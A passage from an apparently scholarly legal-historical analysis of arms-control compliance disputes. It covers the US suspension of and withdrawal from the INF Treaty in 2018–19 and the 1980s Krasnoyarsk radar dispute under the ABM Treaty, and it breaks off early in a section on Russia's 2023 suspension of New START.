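The two sides could have used the commission to go through the flights one by one and compare their data. If they still disagreed, they could have negotiated clearer definitions for the future. But Russia would first have had to admit to the flights from the fixed launcher, and the commission could not make it do so. The commission had no neutral members and no power to enter a test range or demand flight records. Houghton points out that the treaty required the parties to meet but set no procedure for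 the meetings. It provided for no vote, no deadline and no next step if they failed to agree.

Because the commission's proceedings were confidential, outside governments could not use them to judge which side had the better evidence. The commission also made no finding that either side could cite, so when the United States declared a material breach a year after the second session, it had to rely on its own intelligence and the support of its allies.

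## The United States suspends and leaves the INF Treaty, 2018 to 2019

On 20 October 2018, at a rally in Elko, Nevada, President Donald Trump said that the United States would pull out of the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations as the chief reason. According to Hurd and Chachko, he also said that the United States would develop intermediate-range missiles until Russia and China agreed to stop developing theirs. Shortly before the rally, White House officials had indicated that the administration had not yet decided whether to withdraw.

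Trump's speech had no legal effect, and the treaty still bound the United States. Article XV requires a party that withdraws to notify the other and state the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the United States had sent no notice. National Security Adviser John Bolton, who had called for withdrawal in a 2014 newspaper article, flew to Moscow and said that an official announcement would come "in due course". Konstantin Kosachev, a Russian senator, called Trump's words "continuing blackmail rather than an accomplished act of law".

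It was also unclear which legal route Trump had in mind. He spoke of "terminating" the treaty, which could mean leaving under Article XV or ending it because of Russia's breach. Hurd and Chachko thought he and Bolton might have meant only to suspend it.

### What Congress had already found

Two months earlier, Congress had taken its own position in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defence policy law. In section 1244 it expressed the "sense of Congress", a formal opinion that does not bind the president, that Russia's testing and deployment of the missile was a material breach. It concluded that the United States was "legally entitled to suspend the operation of the INF Treaty". Section 1243 required the president to report whether Russia was complying and whether the treaty's main prohibitions still bound the United States under American law.

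Neither section could release the United States from its obligations to Russia, because a state cannot use its own legislation to escape a treaty. But Congress did strengthen the president's position at home, where the Constitution requires the Senate to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority but does not specify who may end them. Presidents have claimed that power since the early twentieth century, and American courts have not stopped them. The Supreme Court declined to rule on President Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, and a federal court dismissed a case that members of Congress brought over the ABM Treaty in 2002.

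The lawyer Scott Anderson noted that Congress had endorsed only suspension, so someone could argue that it had implicitly rejected withdrawal. This argument is weak, because Congress could consider one remedy available without ruling out another. Hurd and Chachko expected Trump to face no serious legal obstacle at home.

### The declaration of material breach

The United States took its first formal step on 4 December 2018, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced at NATO headquarters in Brussels that Russia was in material breach. He said the United States would suspend its obligations in sixty days unless Russia returned to "full and verifiable compliance". The American embassy in Moscow delivered an official note to the Russian foreign ministry immediately afterwards, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Termination of the INF Treaty*. The allies supported the finding the same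 day in NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018).

Until then, as Xiouri points out, the American government had accused Russia of violations but not of material breach. It had therefore left open whether it would respond under the law of treaties or take countermeasures. By using the words "material breach", it committed itself to showing that Russia had broken an essential provision.

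Aljahani complained that neither Trump nor Pompeo had named the provision that Russia broke. The State Department did so in its annual compliance report, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2019), which went to Congress in April 2019. It cited three articles:

- Article I, the general promise not to have missiles of the banned ranges.
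- Article IV, which forbids possessing them or their launchers.
- Article VI, which forbids producing or flight-testing them.

The department found that these obligations were essential to the treaty's object and purpose, which is the test in Article 60(3) of the Vienna Convention. If the American account of the facts is right, this conclusion is hard to dispute, because the INF Treaty abolished a class of weapon and by the end of 2018 the department believed that Russia had fielded several battalions of the 9M729.

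American officials' statements made it easier to suspect that they had decided to leave the treaty before choosing a legal ground. In a briefing that December, a U.S. State Department (2018) official said that the government was "implementing the President's October 20 decision", which suggests that it had decided to leave before it set Russia a deadline for saving the treaty. The same official said that nobody believed Russia would return to compliance. These statements do not make the finding of breach a pretext, since the department had reported the violation every year since 2014.

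### Sixty days of talks

The two governments kept talking before the deadline. On 15 January 2019 Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, met Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov in Geneva and gave him a written list of steps that would bring Russia back into compliance. Ryabkov denied that the missile violated the treaty and, according to the United States, refused to discuss the list.

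On 23 January Russia displayed in Moscow what it said was the 9M729. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. The State Department argued that a display could not account for the missile's earlier flights beyond 500 kilometres. This was a fair point, because nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at it. But attending would have done little harm, and staying away let Russia complain that the Americans had ignored an offer of transparency beyond what the treaty required.

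Russia also took the dispute to the United Nations. On 21 December the General Assembly voted down a Russian draft resolution on the treaty by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions. The United States had campaigned against the draft, arguing that it was an attempt to distract from the violation. Because so many states abstained, the vote is poor evidence of what other governments thought about the alleged breach.

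The American terms were hard to meet in sixty days. Russia had to destroy every 9M729 missile and launcher and all associated equipment, and the United States had to be able to verify it. The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, so the State Department accepted that the two sides would first have to agree on how to check. They had originally taken three years to destroy 2,692 missiles under the treaty, though Russia had far fewer to destroy this time.

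The Russian foreign ministry's rejection of the December note created a further legal problem. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, both sides must then seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The American choice of sixty days instead of three months mattered less than it might seem, because even after three months Article 65 would not have expressly allowed the United States to go ahead over Russia's objection. The American position depends on customary international law being less strict than the Convention.

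### Suspension and notice on the same day

On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave Russia and the "other Treaty Parties" six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV. The State Department announced that the suspension was "in accordance with customary international law", according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*.

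The two steps had different grounds and different consequences:

| | Suspension | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Customary law on material breach | Article XV of the treaty |
| Stated ground | Russia's material breach | Extraordinary events arising from Russia's continued noncompliance |
| Takes effect | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| If Russia complies | The treaty can operate again | The United States can revoke its notice |
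| If the accusation is wrong | The suspension has no lawful basis | The withdrawal stands if the United States acted in good faith |

Article XV does not mention suspension, but this does not rule it out. Aljahani accepts that a state may use a remedy from the general law of treaties even if the treaty itself does not provide for it. The American government could therefore both suspend the treaty and withdraw from it, although each step had to satisfy its own conditions.

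### Whether the treaty had two parties or five

The United States could have terminated the treaty over Russia's breach only if the treaty was still bilateral. Under Article 60(1), the injured party to a bilateral treaty may suspend or terminate it. In October 2018 Hurd and Chachko called the INF Treaty bilateral and concluded that the United States could do either.

Xiouri thinks that the treaty became multilateral when the Soviet Union broke up, with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all inheriting Soviet obligations. Aljahani also counts five parties. On this view the United States had the following options:

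| Basis for acting | What the United States could do | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all parties except Russia, Article 60(2)(a) | Suspend or terminate the treaty | Belarus, Russia's ally, would have to agree |
| Special effect on the United States, Article 60(2)(b) | Suspend the treaty towards Russia | The United States would still owe the missile ban to the other three |
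| Breach that radically changes every party's position, Article 60(2)(c) | Suspend the treaty towards all four | The United States could not end the treaty this way |

Aljahani thinks that the United States could have relied on either of the two provisions that let a single party suspend a treaty. But only Article 60(2)(c) would have freed it to build intermediate-range missiles, because if it had suspended the treaty towards Russia alone, building one would still have broken its promise to Ukraine. Xiouri therefore bases the American suspension on Article 60(2)(c). The International Law Commission had given disarmament treaties as an example of what that provision covers.

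The treaty's text gives some support to the two-party reading, since its drafters wrote Article XV for two sides and required notice to "the other Party". One could argue that the four successor states together became a single party, so that the treaty still had an American side and a formerly Soviet side. The parties' conduct suggests otherwise. The three smaller states sent delegations to the Special Verification Commission, and the United States addressed its 2019 notice to all the parties, as it had in December 2001 when it gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty.

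The five-party reading is therefore better supported. Under that reading, the United States could suspend the treaty for breach but not terminate it alone. Xiouri suggests that this is why the United States used the withdrawal clause. The explanation is sensible, but the American government never gave it, and governments have other reasons to prefer an exit clause.

### Whether the United States suspended the treaty or only its own duties

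American officials nearly always said that the United States had suspended "its obligations", but a suspension under Article 60 releases both sides. If they meant that Russia was still bound and the United States was not, they must have been relying on some other rule.

In its 2019 compliance report, the State Department called the suspension of the INF Treaty a "remedy" for material breach. It used the word "countermeasure" for the American decision to stop exchanging data with Russia and accepting its inspections under the treaty on conventional armed forces in Europe, while still performing that treaty towards its other members. Countermeasures are the obvious alternative legal basis for the INF suspension, because they leave the wrongdoer's duties in force and would fit the American demand that Russia come back into compliance.

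The department evidently knew the difference between the two, which is good evidence that it meant a suspension under the law of treaties. Some official wording also fits that reading better. Congress had referred to suspending "the operation" of the treaty, the phrase used in Article 60, and a U.S. Department of Defense web page lists the treaty itself as suspended from 2 February 2019. In the December note, the United States warned that it would suspend its obligations "between the United States and other Treaty Parties", which at least suggests a change in its relations with all of them.

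The demand that Russia comply is also consistent with a two-way suspension, because the United States could set a condition for restoring the treaty even if Russia owed it nothing in the meantime. But American officials kept describing Russia as bound. When the withdrawal took effect in August, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Russia had "failed to comply with its obligations", in the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). He may have meant violations before February, but Russia could use his wording to claim that the Americans wanted to hold it to a treaty they no longer observed.

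### Russia's suspension

Russia answered within hours. On 2 February President Vladimir Putin met his foreign and defence ministers and announced that Russia was also suspending its participation. The American Society of International Law quotes him as describing this as a response in kind to the American suspension. He also supported developing a land-based, intermediate-range hypersonic missile. He signed a decree on the suspension on 4 March, and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted a law on it on 18 June.

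The Russian government gave two different justifications for suspending the treaty. Putin's words in February suggest that Russia was refusing to perform because the United States had stopped performing, and Hagiwara interprets the suspension this way, as an *exceptio*. Putin's decree, however, suspended the treaty "until the United States of America rectifies its violations" or until the treaty expired. A Russian official likewise described the June law as a response to a "gross violation" by the United States. Xiouri therefore concludes that Russia was relying on Article 60.

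The choice of reading affects the three smaller parties. If the American suspension was valid, Russia no longer owed the missile ban to the United States but still owed it to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The argument that Russia could stop performing because the United States had stopped would not explain why it could also stop performing towards Ukraine. To be free of the treaty altogether, Russia needed a material breach by the United States that radically changed the position of every party. Xiouri's reading fits the decree better, and it also explains what Russia could gain by suspending the treaty after the United States had already done so.

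Russia then had to identify the American breach. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the United States had been violating the treaty "since 1999", when it began testing armed drones. If Russia had known of a violation for twenty years and kept the treaty in force, the United States could argue under Article 45 that Russia had accepted it. Russia could reply that it had protested about the drones and that its complaint about the missile defence site in Romania was much more recent. Neither complaint made a strong case of violation, as the previous section explained.

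Russia also claimed that the American suspension was itself a material breach, which is true only if the suspension was unlawful. Whether Russia's response was lawful towards the United States therefore depends largely on whether the 9M729 could fly more than 500 kilometres. If it could, the United States probably had good grounds to suspend, and Russia needed to prove one of its older complaints. If it could not, the United States had stopped performing without cause, and Russia had a strong case on either of its justifications.

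Aljahani suggests that the two governments could have used arbitration, mediation or a court to establish who was right. Neither had to accept a binding procedure, and they had not settled the facts in the treaty's own commission.

Russia gave no three-month warning either, so on a strict reading of Article 65 its suspension was as defective as the American one. Russia could claim urgency more easily, because the United States had just announced that it would develop missiles the treaty prohibited.

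### Whether cheating was an extraordinary event

The United States could withdraw without winning the argument about the missile. In its Article XV notice, it identified extraordinary events "arising from Russia's continued noncompliance" and concluded that they had jeopardized its supreme interests. Russia disputed the legality of the withdrawal, claiming that it had complied with the treaty and the United States had not.

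Article XV allowed a party to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and required it to include a statement of those events in its notice. This text does not support Aljahani's view that the United States had to prove that such events had occurred and endangered its interests, for example with material evidence. Abram Chayes, the former State Department legal adviser, wrote in 1972 that clauses of this kind leave each part of the test to the "unilateral decision of the withdrawing party". The United States still had to act in good faith, but it could do so without revealing its intelligence.

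Critics can make a better argument about timing. The United States saw the first tests in 2008, publicly accused Russia in 2014 and confirmed the deployment in 2017. Something a government has tolerated for years may look more like an ordinary dispute than an extraordinary event. But Article XV has no deadline, and Russia's move from testing to deployment had made the situation more serious. It would also be odd for a state to lose its right to leave because it first spent years trying to save the treaty.

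A different objection is that the United States had other reasons for leaving. In a fact sheet on the decision, the White House noted that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges. The formal notice, as the State Department described it, relied only on Russia. The notice would have been in bad faith if the Russian violation was only an excuse to leave over China, but the evidence does not show that it was. American officials had pursued the issue of the Russian missile through two administrations, and a government can have more than one genuine reason. Hurd and Chachko add that the United States could also have cited China's missiles, which would only have strengthened its claim.

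Cheating by a treaty partner therefore qualified as an extraordinary event if the American government honestly believed it was happening. There is strong evidence that the government did believe this, whatever Russia's missile could actually do.

### What the suspension added to the withdrawal

If the United States had given notice of withdrawal on 2 February without also suspending the treaty, it would have had to observe the whole treaty until 2 August. It could have continued research, which the treaty allowed, but it could not have built or flight-tested a ground-launched missile of the banned ranges. A valid suspension removed those restrictions at once. In the White House's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), Trump said that the United States would "move forward with developing our own military response options".

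In *Russia to Closely Monitor Washington's Compliance With INF Treaty*, a December 2018 report on the Russian foreign ministry's position, a Russian official played down the change, arguing that there was "virtually nothing to 'suspend'". That was true of most of the treaty, since the parties had long since destroyed the old missiles and completed the inspections. But the ban on new missiles was still in force, and that was the part the United States wanted to be free of.

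Had the United States sent its withdrawal notice on 4 December instead of a sixty-day warning, it would have left the treaty on 4 June 2019. Warning first and then suspending freed it to build missiles four months before that date, though it remained a party two months longer. It does not seem to have used the suspension for a flight test, as its first one came after the exit. It may have used the time to build the missile and prepare the launcher, which Article VI would otherwise have restricted.

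The combination also gave Russia almost eight months, from the December warning to the exit, to accept the American terms. The State Department said it could revoke the withdrawal notice before 2 August and would consider doing so if Russia destroyed the missiles. If that had happened, the parties could have lifted both suspensions and resumed the treaty without asking the US Senate to approve a new one.

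The suspension may have made Russian compliance less likely. Once it was in force, Russia could build more missiles without violating any duty to the United States, and Putin could also cite his own suspension. A state that wants its partner to comply has some reason to keep observing the treaty during the notice period. The American government evidently thought the chance of Russian compliance too small to justify six more months of restraint. Russia's refusal to discuss the January list supports that judgment.

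The breach procedure helped the United States with its allies. Trump's October announcement reportedly dismayed European governments, and the European Union urged the United States to stay in the treaty. The former Pentagon official Jim Miller warned that the announcement made the United States look responsible for ending it. According to the White House, Trump gave Russia the sixty days after consulting Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany and other allies. By 1 February the NATO allies fully supported the suspension and the notice, and said Russia would bear sole responsibility if the treaty ended.

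Some European allies were still unhappy with the suspension. At the Munich Security Conference two weeks later, Merkel blamed years of Russian violations and called the treaty's collapse "unavoidable". But she also said that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty designed for Europe, and that the Europeans were "left sitting there". The European allies were not parties, so they had no vote on the suspension and no right to notice.

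### How the treaty ended for every party

Russia did not return to compliance on American terms, and on 2 August 2019 Pompeo announced that the withdrawal had taken effect. The U.S. government again justified the withdrawal under Article XV, saying that Russia's missile directly threatened the United States and its allies. Bugos (2019) noted in *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* that only New START still limited American and Russian deployments of nuclear weapons.

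Russia declared that the treaty had ended for all five parties. If the treaty was bilateral, the US withdrawal was enough to end it, because a two-party treaty cannot continue with one party. If it was multilateral, Russia's position is harder to explain, because when one member leaves such a treaty, the others normally remain bound to each other. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would then still have had to observe the missile ban among themselves.

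Xiouri finds it unclear which rule ended the treaty for the other parties. She suggests that it may have ended by consent under Article 54(b) of the Vienna Convention, which lets the parties terminate a treaty at any time if they all agree. Russia said that the treaty was over, and Belarus and Ukraine made similar statements. Xiouri does not cite one from Kazakhstan, whose consent would also be required. Kazakhstan may have agreed by accepting the outcome without protest, though that is a weak basis for ending a treaty.

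Another explanation is that the treaty lost its purpose when the United States left, and Xiouri agrees that it did. The treaty was a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it would make little sense as a missile ban among four former Soviet republics. But the law of treaties has no general rule that a treaty ends when it becomes pointless. A party has to invoke a recognized ground, such as a fundamental change of circumstances, and none of the four appears to have done so.

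Consent is the best available explanation for why the treaty ended for all five parties, despite the missing statement from Kazakhstan. They had all attended meetings and received notices, but they treated the American departure as if it ended a two-party treaty. If the treaty had survived among the remaining four, Ukraine would still have been barred from building ground-launched missiles of these ranges when Russia invaded in 2022, unless it found a ground to suspend or leave.

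### Missile tests and Russia's moratorium after the exit

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile with a conventional warhead from San Nicolas Island in California. The Pentagon reported that the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. In December, the United States tested a ground-launched ballistic missile over a similar distance. The Congressional Research Service had estimated that new American ballistic missiles similar to the Pershing II of the 1980s would take at least five years to deploy.

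For the August test the United States used a Mk-41 launcher, the type at the centre of Russia's complaint about the missile defence site in Romania. Under the treaty, once a launcher had fired a banned cruise missile, every launcher of the same type counted as banned. The test broke no rule because the treaty had ended. It also did not prove that the site in Romania had been a violation, because the Pentagon said that the test system was different from the one deployed there. But it showed that the United States could fire a cruise missile from a Mk-41 on land, which made Russia's suspicion more reasonable than American officials had acknowledged.

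After the American exit, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until the United States did so there. NATO largely discounted the offer because it believed that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. The moratorium was a political promise with no inspections, and Russia did not apply it to the 9M729, which it still claimed had a range below 500 kilometres. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

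On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, which it had offered as a partial substitute for the INF Treaty, and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia. Russia did not have to give six months' notice or identify a breach, as the treaty would have required. As of 2026, the treaty no longer restricts either government.

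## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the decision not to declare a material breach, 1983 to 1989

In the summer of 1988 President Ronald Reagan had to decide whether to declare the Soviet Union in material breach of the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences. His government had much better evidence than the United States would later publish about the 9M729. The violation was a huge radar station that satellites could photograph, and the Soviet Union had let members of Congress film inside it. Reagan did not declare a breach, and a year later the Soviet Union admitted the violation and promised to remove the radar.

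### An early-warning radar in the wrong place

In 1983, American satellites spotted a large phased-array radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. Radars of this type steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, and this one had separate buildings for transmitting and receiving.

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. These figures come from *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the American government's secret instructions to its negotiators, since published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series.

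A radar on the coast can warn of incoming missiles, but one deep inside the country can also predict where the warheads will land and help direct interceptors against them, a task called battle management. Such radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. If both sides kept them out of the interior, each could expect years of notice before the other had a nationwide defence.

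The Soviet Union said the station tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed large phased-array radars to do. American officials replied that its antenna pointed at the horizon, as an early-warning radar's antenna must, and that it resembled radars the Soviet Union itself had described as early-warning stations. The station could not follow spacecraft launched from existing Soviet ranges into orbit or back to the ground, and it would only occasionally detect satellites in higher orbits. In a September 1988 *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, American negotiators partly blamed the 1972 treaty, because the two sides had not agreed on criteria that would have ruled out the space-tracking "cover story".

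At least one senior Soviet official privately agreed with the Americans. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the Communist Party's defence department, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published his note.

The Soviet motive was less clear. Twenty senators suspected that the radar was meant for battle management, because its inland site was near many Soviet missile bases and reduced Soviet warning time by at least six minutes. CIA director William Webster thought the radar probably filled a gap in the Soviet warning network, and that the builders had avoided the correct site because it was wasteland. The intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the radar could manage a battle. Its purpose affected how dangerous the violation was, but its location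 broke Article VI(b) even if it was only an early-warning radar.

### The split among Reagan's advisers

The United States had raised the radar at eight sessions of the Standing Consultative Commission, the ABM Treaty's compliance body. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, an official advisory panel told Reagan in December 1983 that the Soviet Union had committed "material breaches" of half its arms agreements, and it treated the radar as the most serious case. In October 1987 the Soviet Union announced a halt to construction but left the buildings standing.

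The two governments had to review the treaty every five years, and the third review was due by 2 October 1988. On 28 June Senator Malcolm Wallop and 19 colleagues, including the Republican leader Bob Dole, urged Reagan to declare a material breach at the review. They argued that he would damage American credibility if he retreated from his earlier finding that the violation went to the heart of the treaty.

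Reagan discussed the request with his senior advisers on 6 July. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records their positions:

| Adviser | Was it a material breach? | Advice to Reagan |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Carlucci, defense secretary | Yes | Declare it at the review, then work out a response with Congress |
| William Burns, arms control director | Yes | Threaten a declaration at the review and make it if the Soviet Union refused to act |
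| Edward Rowny, arms control adviser | Yes | Declare it and respond by suspending only part of the treaty |
| William Graham, science adviser | Yes | Declare it and fully fund missile defence |
| William Webster, CIA director | Yes | None |
| John Whitehead and Max Kampelman, State Department | Not at present | Keep pressing the Soviet Union without a declaration |
| Robert Herres, Joint Chiefs of Staff | Not until the radar operated | Do not declare it |
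| Paul Nitze, arms control adviser | Gave no view | Avoid the term and respond in other ways |

Five days later, *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that Webster had endorsed the accusation. He did call the radar a material breach, but according to the minutes he declined to join the policy debate.

Nobody disputed that the siting rule was essential to the treaty, which met most of the definition of material breach. The legal disagreement was over whether an unfinished radar could violate the rule seriously enough to qualify. Kampelman reported that Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, thought it could not. Attorney General Edwin Meese answered that a burglar who climbs in and out of a window has still committed a crime.

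Sofaer's view had some basis in the text, since Article VI(b) forbids a party to "deploy" such radars. It also resembled the later ruling in the Danube case, where the International Court of Justice treated construction as mere preparation. But the ABM Treaty's siting rule protected the years of warning that construction gave. If the United States had to wait until the radar worked to declare a material breach, it would already have lost that time. Carlucci and Meese therefore had the stronger legal argument.

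### Why a declaration needed a response

Most of the debate was about what would happen after a declaration. Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, set out the arguments on both sides in a staff paper attached to his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. Supporters thought a declaration was the only honest course. They feared that if Reagan did not act on such a clear case, no later president would act on a less clear one, and the Soviet Union would conclude that the United States did not take compliance seriously.

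Opponents listed five costs:

- Other governments might think the United States was hurrying to escape the ABM Treaty before Reagan left office.
- Congress might pass laws to keep the country in the treaty. These could weaken the American position in talks on missile defence and restrict Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).
- If no response followed, the United States would keep its legal right to act but might find it politically harder to use.
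- Inaction after a declaration might look weak to the Soviet Union.
- All of this could undermine American efforts to make the Soviet Union comply with other agreements.

Three of the five arguments against a declaration depended on the United States having no response ready. As the opponents pointed out, governments normally announce a material breach together with what they will do about it, because declaring a breach means claiming a right to suspend some or all of the treaty. The United States could already take any military step within the treaty's limits, so a declaration would add only the right to exceed them.

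Most of Reagan's advisers did not want to use that right. Secretary of State George Shultz, who was travelling, warned that the Soviet Union was better placed to build missile defences quickly if the limits disappeared. Graham disagreed and wanted to eventually leave the treaty for the sake of SDI, but he too thought the American advantage depended on money from Congress. Powell told the meeting that "we are kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning changes to weapons programmes. Carlucci conceded that the government should have had one ready. One idea from Powell's staff was to keep old missile submarines in service.

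Kampelman described "material breach" as "magic words that signal an intent to withdraw". Shultz told Reagan in a message that declaring one would be "bad policy and bad politics". Rowny answered that the United States could suspend part of the treaty and make clear that it would keep the rest. Article 60 does allow partial suspension, but this option would have been of little use unless the United States could identify a part it wanted to suspend.

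Nitze also feared that the Soviet Union would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to tie the Americans up "for years", and Webster, another senior official, predicted similar delays. This fear was probably exaggerated, since the United States had never joined the Convention.

In *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, Powell's staff advised against declaring a material breach. They thought reporters and Congress would immediately ask why Reagan was acting now and what he would do next. Nothing at the radar had changed since the construction halt, and earlier searches for responses to Soviet violations had mostly failed. But some of the staff warned that Reagan would probably lose the chance to make the declaration if he waited.

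### Warnings without a declaration in Geneva

In August Reagan decided not to declare a breach before or during the review, but he left the question open for later. *National Security Decision Directive 312*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, instructed the delegation to tell the Soviet Union that he would have to consider declaring a breach if the radar stayed. The delegation was also to say that, while the radar stood, the United States would sign no new treaty on missile defence or on long-range nuclear weapons, the subject of the START negotiations. The Defense Department had until 1 November to prepare possible responses.

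The White House made the warning public in a statement on 8 August (Reagan Library, 1988) and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar "without condition". The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet delegate, admitted over lunch with Burns that the station was in the wrong place. He offered to limit its beam and admit American inspectors, then hinted that his government might destroy it if the two sides issued a statement of satisfaction with the treaty. Six days later he said that he had no authority to agree to destroy it and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. He proposed that the two countries run the station together to track objects in deep space. A *Foreign Relations of the United States* Editorial Note reproduces the messages to Powell that describe these exchanges.

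Burns refused every offer short of destroying the radar, because a modified or shared radar could become a warning station again much faster than the Soviet Union could build a new one. The conference ended on 31 August without a joint statement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) repeated the U.S. warning and added that nothing at the conference had reduced U.S. rights under international law. This was a sensible precaution against a later claim that the United States had accepted the violation by keeping the treaty in force.

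The *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988), issued the next day, maintained that the station was for space tracking. The Soviet Union offered to dismantle the station's equipment verifiably if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "in the form in which it was signed in 1972", a condition that could have constrained SDI. It also accused the United States of violating the treaty with new phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The Americans answered that both sites had early-warning radars in 1972 and that the treaty permitted modernization. Karpov replied that none of the old radars was phased-array, which made this complaint more serious than the space-tracking claim, though it could not excuse the Krasnoyarsk radar.

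By the time Shultz met Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in September, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had publicly proposed turning the station into an international space research centre. Shevardnadze also repeated an older offer to dismantle it if the United States promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. Shultz said a research centre would be acceptable only if the radar itself was removed. Karpov then suggested removing just the transmitting antenna. He explained that the Soviet Union had perhaps spent a billion rubles on the site and wanted to save what it could, according to Burns's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988) in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

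On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time to change the finding to a "Material Breach". The entry is quoted in a Foreign Relations of the United States *Editorial Note*.

### Why the Soviet Union gave up the radar

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would remove the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. That month his government stopped making START conditional on an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported in May 1990 that work to dismantle the station had begun.

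The threat of a breach declaration does not explain this timing well. The Soviet Union had stopped construction ten months before the August 1988 warnings, and in the weeks after the warnings its negotiators still attached conditions or tried to keep part of the radar. They dropped these demands only after Reagan had left office without declaring a breach.

The threat to declare a material breach had some effect. Shevardnadze told Shultz that the Soviet Union would have preferred to handle the matter privately, and had gone public because of American accusations, including talk of a material breach (*Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States). He later said that one reason for dismantling the station was to save the ABM Treaty. The United States might have ended that treaty by declaring a breach, but SDI also threatened it, so his remark does not show that the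 legal claim worried him much.

The American refusal to sign START probably did more to get the radar dismantled. It withheld something the Soviet Union wanted without requiring the United States to give up any treaty limits. Shevardnadze named the strategic arms agreement as another reason for the dismantling, and in May 1990 officials from both countries linked the two. But the United States had maintained the same refusal throughout the 1988 talks and had received only partial offers.

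Gorbachev's change of policy best explains why those partial offers became an unconditional one. Soviet officials had known about the violation since at least 1986, and the decision to build the radar was made under Leonid Brezhnev. Shevardnadze acknowledged complaints from some people, apparently in the military, that the government was forgetting Soviet interests. He presented the admission of the violation as part of a foreign policy that corrected mistakes instead of hiding them. He was defending the decision in public, however, and had good reason not to describe it as a concession to American pressure.

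## Suspension and countermeasures without withdrawal under New START, 2023 to 2026

When Russia suspended New START in 2023, the United States rejected the suspension as invalid, kept its forces within the treaty's limits, and withheld data and inspections from Russia as countermeasures. In the INF Treaty dispute, by contrast, it had declared a material breach and withdrawn. Both governments said they were respecting New START's limits until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but by then neither had inspected the other's bases for almost six years.

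### What New START limited and how the parties checked it

From February 2018 New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia each no more than:

- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

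The warhead limit was the hardest to check, because satellites alone could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Each side therefore declared twice a year how many warheads it had at each base, and notified the other when missiles moved in or out of service. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of these, the host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. A Bilateral Consultative Commission was to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems.

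By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the *American Journal of International Law*. In 2021 they had extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed.

### From halted inspections to suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States lifted its pause in June 2022 and asked to inspect a Russian site in August. Russia responded by "temporarily" exempting all its facilities, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In November it called off a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission four days before the start. According to an article in Lawfare,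 Russia was protesting against American support for Ukraine, which it described as part of a "full-blown hybrid war".

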